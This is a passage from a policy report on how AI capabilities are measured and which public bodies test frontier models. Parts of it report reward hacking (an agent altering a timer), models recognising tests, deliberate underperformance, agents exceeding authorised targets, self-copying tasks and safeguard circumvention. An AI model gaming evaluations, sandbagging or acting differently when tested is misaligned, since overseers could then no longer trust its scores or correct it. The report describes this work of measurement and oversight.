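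Public money would remove the private donor altogether. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute asks in Transformer why Congress relies on the technology industry for expertise it could hire itself. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that an equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment would now cost close to $100 million a year. For comparison, Meta and Google together spent $42.5 million on lobbying in 2025, on all issues including AI. But governments have interests too. A government that has promised savings from AI may prefer courses that promote it, and Congress closed the original office partly because members disliked what it told them. It would be cheaper to start with the permanent testing specialists at GAO or CRS, agencies that both parties already use.

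Publishing the syllabus, as Stanford does for its boot camp, lets anyone check how a course's time is divided. A syllabus can't show which arguments a teacher made with conviction, so organisers should also publish the slides and, where the speakers agree, recordings.

Inviting teachers who disagree is probably the most useful of these remedies, provided they address the same question in front of the same class. Samuelson could not balance a lecture on regulation by talking about investments. If the subject is whether Congress should override state AI laws, an opponent and a supporter should each get an hour, and then each should answer the other's best argument. A company or a safety foundation could fund such a session without gaining much, and its willingness to fund one would be a fair test of its claim that it only wants officials to be better informed.

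Horizon, TechCongress and the company-funded tours could also make their influence measurable by publishing who applied, who took part and when. Researchers could then compare offices that got a fellow or a trip early with similar offices that got one later, much as Ash and colleagues did with judges. With a few dozen participants a year, this would take several years, but the first such estimate for Manne's course was published decades after the course ended.

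## How are AI capabilities measured over time?

Even an unbiased course can mislead officials if it uses last year's figures on AI capabilities. How quickly those figures go out of date depends on how fast AI is improving. A single test can't measure that rate, so testers have to run successive models on the same tasks, or on tasks of known difficulty, for years.

### From a test to a trend

The best-known trend of this kind is METR's time horizon, which rates models by the length of task they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the easiest, a person spends three seconds picking out the right kind of file from a list of four. In one of the harder ones, a programmer spends eight hours speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. A computer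 scores every task, which lets METR run thousands of attempts but rules out work that only a person can judge.

To find out how long each task takes a person, the researchers then timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. The attempts took more than 2,500 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. If one programmer takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half.

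When a new model comes out, METR's staff connect it to a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and passes the results back to it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they choose the scaffold and fix avoidable failures on a small practice set of tasks, so that they don't tune the model to the main set. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set, look for cheating, rescore suspect runs and calculate the result. This takes at least a week or two.

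Finally, they plot each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Over that period, it doubled about every seven months.

### Fitting a time horizon

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The formula is easier to read as odds:

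P(success) ÷ P(failure) = (h ÷ t)^β

In an invented test, a model attempts five tasks at each of five lengths, six times each, which makes 30 runs per length.

| Task length | Successes in 30 runs | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 23 | 77% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 21 | 70% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 16 | 53% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 9 | 30% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 6 | 20% | 20% |

These results are most likely if h = 2 hours and β = 1. When β is 1, the odds of success are h ÷ t, so the odds for a 30-minute task are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

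So this model has a 50% horizon of two hours but an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes. Real models show a similar gap. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the ratio at about four. If the same curve held at 99%, the invented model's horizon would be about 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure them. A long 50% horizon should therefore offer little reassurance to a benefits office that wants to automate payments.

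The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can do by how long they would take a person, though people often misread it as the time the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The measure also assumes that the person is new to the project. When METR had contractors fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes might therefore count as a task of 100 minutes to six hours.

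A model with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for the energy regulator in the earlier example, who assumed that each attempt to break into a network was independent. If a model always breaks into a third of networks, never breaks into another third and has an even chance on each attempt with the rest, ten attempts at each network will raise the share it breaks into at least once from 50% to about 67%. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the share would be 99.9%. The regulator should ask whether the failures were spread across all the networks or always happened on the same ones.

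### How fast does a briefing age?

If a measured quantity doubles every d months, a briefing that is a months old is out by a factor of

2^(a ÷ d)

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of tasks they can complete measured in human working time, has reached about a working week and keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

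| Doubling time | 3 months old | 6 months old | 12 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |

At the latest rate, a briefing that gave a horizon of four hours a year ago should now give 40 hours. GAO's two-page Spotlights take three months to produce, so a figure in the first draft would be too low by a factor of 1.8 on the day of publication if nobody updated it. In an 18-month study of the kind the Office of Technology Assessment used to write, it would be too low by a factor of 32. An office that can tolerate an error of a factor of two has to replace its figures each time the horizon doubles, which is every d months, or about three times a year at the latest rate.

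The formula fits the record fairly well. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Ten months of growth at the latest rate would increase that 6.9-fold to 34 hours, close to the horizon of a working week that METR measured in November, though METR had changed its tasks in between. People who follow AI for a living made worse predictions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one in five chance of exceeding about 40. By early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

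The doubling time is an estimate that depends on which tasks METR uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the models that METR could still run. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth over one year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold, although most of the models were the same in both estimates. Statistical uncertainty alone puts the new doubling time between 107 and 161 days, or growth over one year between 4.8-fold and 10.6-fold. A briefing can safely warn that last year's time horizon is several times too low, but it shouldn't present a figure adjusted for growth as a measurement.

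News reports can introduce further errors. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, but it was seven. An official who relied on the article would think progress had barely accelerated since 2025.

The pace may also change again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If progress on any measure doubles in speed, its doubling time halves and its yearly growth factor is squared, so an eightfold yearly increase becomes a 64-fold one.

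A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon does not always reflect the same gain in ability, nor does it make the model ten times more dangerous or useful. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is closer to what METR assumed.

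### When the tasks run out

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. In the invented test, the 4-hour and 8-hour tasks show where success drops below half. If a better model completed almost all of them, the results would fit a curve that crosses 50% at 20 hours about as well as one that crosses it at 200 hours.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, equivalent to about 13 months of progress at the latest doubling time. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein warned readers to take the noise in this estimate seriously. By May, METR had added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

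Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because skilled people have to spend days on each one. In January METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. METR added Claude Mythos to its main chart in May and did not publish a new version until November. Horizons would have roughly tripled in those six months at the latest rate, so the chart's newest point was badly out of date by then.

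### The same model at 70% and at 100%

In less than a year, models can go from failing an ordinary benchmark to scoring so high that it no longer measures their progress. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts models into small interactive games without telling them the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model has to explore each game, work out how it behaves and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People could solve all the games. The software company Noqta reports on its blog that the best model at launch scored 0.37%, and that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% about four months later.

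| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, by July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The final 100% came only with a special setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC Prize's figure for the standard setup is 70.3%, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in his newsletter in November.

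ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. A model in the standard setup is at a disadvantage similar to that of a chess player who forgets her plan after every move and has only a notepad to remind her.

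OpenAI had complained about this in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that customers can turn on both settings and that testing without them understates what the model can do. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings so that it can compare all models fairly.

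Both sides have a point because they want to know different things. A minister who wants to know which company has the best model should compare scores on one common setup. The adapted score is a better guide to what a model could do in the hands of a capable user, including a criminal, because that user will turn on whatever helps. For GPT-6 Astra, the setup mattered more than how much the model reasoned. With its reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The adapted run at high effort also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

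A law that imposed extra duties on any model scoring above 85% would cover GPT-6.2 Astra under one setup and exempt it under the other. Unless the law specified the setup, the developer could advertise the higher score and submit the lower one to the regulator.

Comparing scores from different setups also distorts the trend. Many outlets, including The Next Web, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

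ARC-AGI-3 is one of several benchmarks on which AI scores are now at or near the maximum. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98% on a hard mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A regulator who had planned to track progress with these three tests would need new ones.

### One number for many tests

A combined index can track progress after individual benchmarks stop being informative. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. Its statistical method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, much as examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers. If models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took a harder one, B's results connect the two tests and allow a comparison between A and C. The index can therefore include GPT-4 and today's models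 even if no single test is informative about both.

The drawback of a capability index is that its units mean nothing by themselves. A legislator can picture a task that takes a week, but not a score of 166. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that score for GPT-6 Astra, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A committee worried about AI writing malicious software would need the software engineering scores, and could draw the wrong conclusion from the overall ones.

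Indices also have the same gaps as their benchmarks. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress accelerated around 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. It warned that these measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check a model's work and developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. Progress may have accelerated less in work that is harder to check.

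### Work without an answer key

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standards they would apply to a colleague. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced one too crowded to read easily.

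A 65% score here is still a failure, because an editor would send back every one of those pieces. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each of them 90% of the time, independently, its average score will be 90%, but it will meet all ten in only about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). Automating the task requires meeting all ten. Small gains in the average can therefore make little practical difference for a long time and then quite suddenly make a task worth handing over. Epoch had already dropped one charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

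In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two at the top of the index. None met the staff standard, including GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch is one small organisation, and its staff may have been strict because they were judging whether AI could do their own jobs. But an official who had seen only the ARC-AGI-3 score would probably have expected GPT-6.2 Astra to pass.

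Newsroom America reports similar results from METR's November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI can improve quickly even while its scores remain low. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which human judges compare AI's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. The best model at the test's launch matched the professional on 2.5% of projects, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. AI still fails most of the projects, but an official who quoted the first figure would understate its performance by a factor of about six.

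There is some evidence that AI improves more slowly on messy work than on tidy tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than the internal figures, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. These are one commentator's estimates, and he had to convert index scores into horizons to make them. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. But that was in early 2025, before much of the recent training on checkable problems, so it is weak evidence about current models. The ageing formula is most reliable for software tasks with clear answers. The doubling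 time could be considerably longer in an official's own field.

### Does AI help the person using it?

All the tests so far measure AI working alone. An uplift study measures how much AI improves a person's performance. Researchers randomly give some participants access to a model and let the others work without it:

uplift = average result with AI − average result without AI

This would be the right kind of evidence for the earlier bill on help with biological weapons, but it can contradict other measures. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that early-2025 models slowed experienced software developers by 19%. At the time, o3 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people nearly two hours. Both results could hold if the developers knew their projects well, because a time horizon compares AI with someone new to the project. The same models might have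 helped a newcomer a great deal.

Uplift studies need many participants. In a hypothetical study, 100 untrained volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with a search engine and 100 others attempt it with an AI model. Ten of the first group and 15 of the second succeed. The estimated uplift is 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +14, so the model may have added nothing or more than doubled the success rate. Reliably detecting a real rise from 10% to 15% would take nearly 700 people in each group. By the time researchers had recruited and supervised that many people, the developer would probably have replaced the model. A finding of no uplift goes out of date sooner than a finding of large uplift, because a later model is unlikely to help less.

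### Cheating, test recognition and luck

A model can pass a test without doing the work. An agent that has to make a program run faster might alter the timer instead, and automatic scoring would record a success. Evaluators call this reward hacking. METR searches for it with keywords and other AI models, then has several people review the suspect runs. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Removing 16% of the successes would turn a 50% success rate into 42%. Training a model on the test questions, or on very similar ones, can also inflate its score.

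A model that recognises tests can make the results wrong in either direction. It will look weaker than it is if it holds back in a test of dangerous abilities, and safer than it is if it behaves well only when it detects a test. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The new model may be much better behaved, but a model that had learned to spot this kind of test would also score 0%, so the result needs other evidence to support it, such as records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use. Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

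Then there is luck. For a model that solves a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

± 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A model that scores 70% on a 100-task benchmark has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, so a competitor that scores 74% may be no better. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the margin. Running the same 100 tasks four times helps much less, because the repeat runs measure how consistent the model is on those tasks, not how well it would do on others.

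More runs don't reduce errors in the human baseline. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could make METR's horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every person METR timed took twice as long as a typical expert, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but each would still be the same multiple of the one before. The trend would be wrong too, however, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

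### Questions to ask of any score

A developer announces that its new model succeeds at 90% of the tasks in a test of breaking into computer networks, up from 44% for the previous model. An official with no technical training could ask:

- When did you run the test, and have you built or released a stronger model since?
- Did both models get the same tools, memory, spending limit and number of attempts?
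- How many different tasks were there, and what is the margin of error?
- What do skilled people score on these tasks, and did you time them or estimate?
- Does the model fail the same tasks every time?
- Who read through the successes to look for cheating?
- Could the model have seen the tasks in training, or have known that it was in a test?
- What does a real attack involve that the test leaves out?
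- Has anyone outside the company got the same result?

The announced improvement could come entirely from a difference in the number of attempts. If the old model had one try at each task and the new one had four, the two could be equally capable. A model that succeeds 44% of the time will succeed at least once in four independent tries about 90% of the time (1 − 0.56⁴).

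## Which public bodies track AI capabilities?

A few public bodies can repeat a developer's tests on an unreleased model, which other outsiders can rarely do. Britain and the United States each set up such a body in 2023, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models. Several international bodies also report on what AI can do, though they mostly summarise evidence others have gathered.

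### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating and that the pace surprised even them. Sunak announced the institute that November. Its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security.

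The UK's AISI tests models before and after release, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The tests assess how much models could help with cyberattacks or with dangerous chemistry and biology, whether they could evade human control, and how easily users can get round their safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, CAISI, and more than three times the staff. CAISI has about $15 million this year, so AISI must have close to $90 million.

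By most accounts, AISI spends the money well. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting top technical staff for less than companies pay. Several other countries' institutes run their tests on Inspect, software that AISI gives away.

AISI has no power to make a developer hand over a model. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Politico then reported that the White House had asked the leading developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

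A 17-day gap hardly matters for tracking long-term trends, but it matters much more for testing before release, which is meant to give the developer time to fix what the testers find. AISI could still test any model on public sale, and it published results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, but customers were already using the model by then.

### What AISI has found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025 and draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. It reports rapid improvement in every field AISI tested:

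| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% success (early 2024) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert over an hour | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | 5% success (2023) | 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | Below PhD-level experts (2022) | Up to 60% above them |

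One AISI result is directly relevant to the earlier bill about biological weapons. AISI asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. Odds differ from success rates, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's success rate would be about 34%, not 47%. The result covers only writing a protocol, so the legislator would still need a result for practical work.

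AISI found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as to break those of another model released six months earlier, at least for some kinds of malicious request. But it found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. Models could also deliberately do badly on a test when AISI told them to, though it had no evidence at that point of a model doing so unprompted.

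The Trends Report found that the length of cyber task a model could complete doubled roughly every eight months. In 2026 AISI reported that this length was doubling every few months, that the pace had increased over time, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It also found that limiting an agent's computing power changes both its measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. The Trends Report had already acknowledged that it might underestimate what models could do.

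AISI had not issued a second edition by late October 2026. It had published about 40 blog posts since the start of February, on subjects from new models' hacking skills to cheating in tests. The posts are far more current than a yearly report could be, but an official who wants the overall trend has to piece it together from results on different tests.

### Has Britain passed the promised law?

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models, but no bill has appeared. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, states that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI and that AISI is not a regulator. It lists ten gaps, including the lack of a legal right to test models.

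On 12 October, the government said it would look at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI threats, and a week later it tabled an amendment to add new powers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with the details left to later regulations. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reads it much more broadly. According to Smith, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and penalise those that refused.

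The powers would apply to a developer through its customers. If an energy company relied on a model, for example, the developer could count as a critical supplier. That makes sense for protecting the power grid, but it may not help AISI with unreleased models, which have no customers yet.

Smith objects that Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer and needs quick access to foreign models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. A developer could respond to a heavy inspection regime by launching later in Britain or not at all. This is a good reason to keep any new power narrow, but a weaker argument against a simple duty to let AISI test a model, because the delays she cites happened without such a duty.

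### The American centre and its agreements

The American counterpart has always been part of NIST, the standards agency, but has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and foreign models. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

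NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. The centre evaluates models for demonstrable risks such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, compares American systems with foreign ones, and checks foreign systems for hidden backdoors. It must also guard American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. A foreign regulator that wants to restrict an American model might therefore reasonably hesitate to rely on the centre's test results, because the centre's job includes opposing the restriction.

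The centre tests American models by agreement with their developers. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* describes the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Transformer reports later ones with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down the section of its website about the later agreements and gave no explanation. A month earlier, the White House had removed the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job.

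Still, the centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Developers, however, have no legal duty to give it a model or to act on its findings. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The companies write those documents and may leave out some of CAISI's work, especially anything sensitive. But the gap is consistent with AISI's larger budget and staff.

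Congress could make testing compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which has passed. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to do the testing. All three would let the government block a dangerous model. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it quickly, the centre would depend on companies' voluntary cooperation well into 2028.

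### How many months behind is a Chinese model?

CAISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission because anyone can download them. Its staff downloaded the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own servers for *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment is dated 8 July, although the administration had told CAISI in June to stop publishing such reports.

Statements that China is "eight months behind" in AI come from assessments like this one. CAISI first runs many models on many tests and combines the results into one score for each model, using the same family of methods as Epoch's index. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

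odds are multiplied by 10^(points ÷ 400)

The next step is to plot the scores of the best American models against their release dates. CAISI then finds when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score:

lag = release date of the Chinese model − date when an American model first scored as high

| Chinese model | Date | Comparable American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | April 2026 | The best of about August 2025 | About 8 months |
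| GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber only | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |

Uncertainty in the scores makes it a mistake to conclude that China caught up by two months between April and June. If the best American score rose from 1,000 in December to 1,200 in June, or about 33 points a month, a Chinese model released in June with a score of 1,000 would be six months behind. If that model's score were uncertain by 50 points either way, the lag would be uncertain by a month and a half either way.

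The lag also depends on how fast the leader is improving. In the same example the gap is 200 points, so if the Chinese model solves a task half the time, the American model solves it about 76% of the time. If American developers had made that progress in three months instead of six, the same gap in ability would count as a three-month lag. A minister who heard that the lag had halved might think that export controls had failed, when in fact American progress had sped up.

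The choice of tests affects the measured lag even more. On three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored between 95.0% and 99.5%, so an index made only of those tests would show almost no lag. On PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into an attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

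CAISI wrote the software test PortBench and keeps it private, which made it useful for checking a claim by Z.ai. The company had announced that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on this uncontaminated test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI also tested the leading American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. Ordinary customers can't switch off these safeguards, which is a good argument for government access.

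CAISI compares Chinese models with those that American companies have announced, but those companies have better models in-house. However well CAISI chooses its tests, it is therefore measuring the lag between the two countries' public models, and America's real lead is probably longer.

AISI's results offer an independent check on the cyber figure. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. In July, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another open Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models at cyber tasks.

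This is more useful to the energy regulator in the earlier example than knowing who is winning. If the pattern holds, the regulator can expect an open model to be able to break into a typical company's network about four to seven months after a closed American model can. Companies that take a year to repair known flaws would not finish in time. Users who run an open model on their own computers can also remove its safeguards, and GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten attack-building tasks even with its safeguards in place.

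### What the American centre would cost

The Institute for Progress, or IFP, a Washington think tank, has estimated what the centre would need to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it:

| | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| Available in 2026 | About $15 million |
| Requested by the president for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited version of the tasks | $26 million |
| IFP's estimate for all the tasks | $84 million |

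The $15 million consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. To reach the $84 million, IFP sorted the tasks in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan into four groups. It estimated how many people each group would need, after talking to staff at evaluation organisations and looking at the size of AISI and similar bodies, and assumed each person would cost about $350,000 a year including overheads. It estimated $3.5 million for recruiting AI experts, $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field, and $10.2 million for sharing results and working with industry and other countries.

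That makes $52 million, or nearly 150 people. The rest goes to managers and support staff, other overheads, outside contracts and computing. IFP allows 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, or about $5.7 million, which looks low. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000 in the standard setup, so the budget would cover about 220 such runs a year across all models and kinds of risk. AISI found that results depend on how much computing power an agent may use, which suggests that tests that use little computing power will miss abilities.

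IFP wrote the estimate to persuade Congress and the administration to spend more, and it lists several ways to find the money. It compares the $84 million with the price of one F-35 fighter, which makes almost any civilian programme look cheap. It also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if its centre received the same share of the government budget as AISI does in Britain. That seems inconsistent with Transformer's figures. If AISI has about $90 million and American federal spending is roughly four times British government spending, an equal share would be nearer $360 million.

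The advocacy doesn't make the main estimate wrong, and readers can check the estimate's assumptions. But the $84 million is the cost of all the tasks the Action Plan recommends, and Congress could decide that the centre should test models for dangerous abilities and leave tasks such as hackathons and international standards to somebody else. Even IFP's limited version would cost more than the $20 million ceiling that House rules imposed on a bill this summer to put the centre into law.

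### The European Union and the international bodies

The European Commission has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act also lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code if necessary.

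A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. The panel can send a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a risk across the EU, and the Office can then investigate. The Commission may also appoint outside experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model. These powers could make the AI Office the strongest of the testing bodies, but they are four months old and will achieve little without testers as good as AISI's.

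Ten governments and public bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network mostly works on testing methods. In February, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a first list of agreed practices for automated tests, and the members met again in Seoul in July. They have also run joint exercises, including one in 2025 on whether AI agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud. For a country such as Kenya, agreed methods may be more useful than another test score, because a small team can use them to judge whether a large institute's result is sound.

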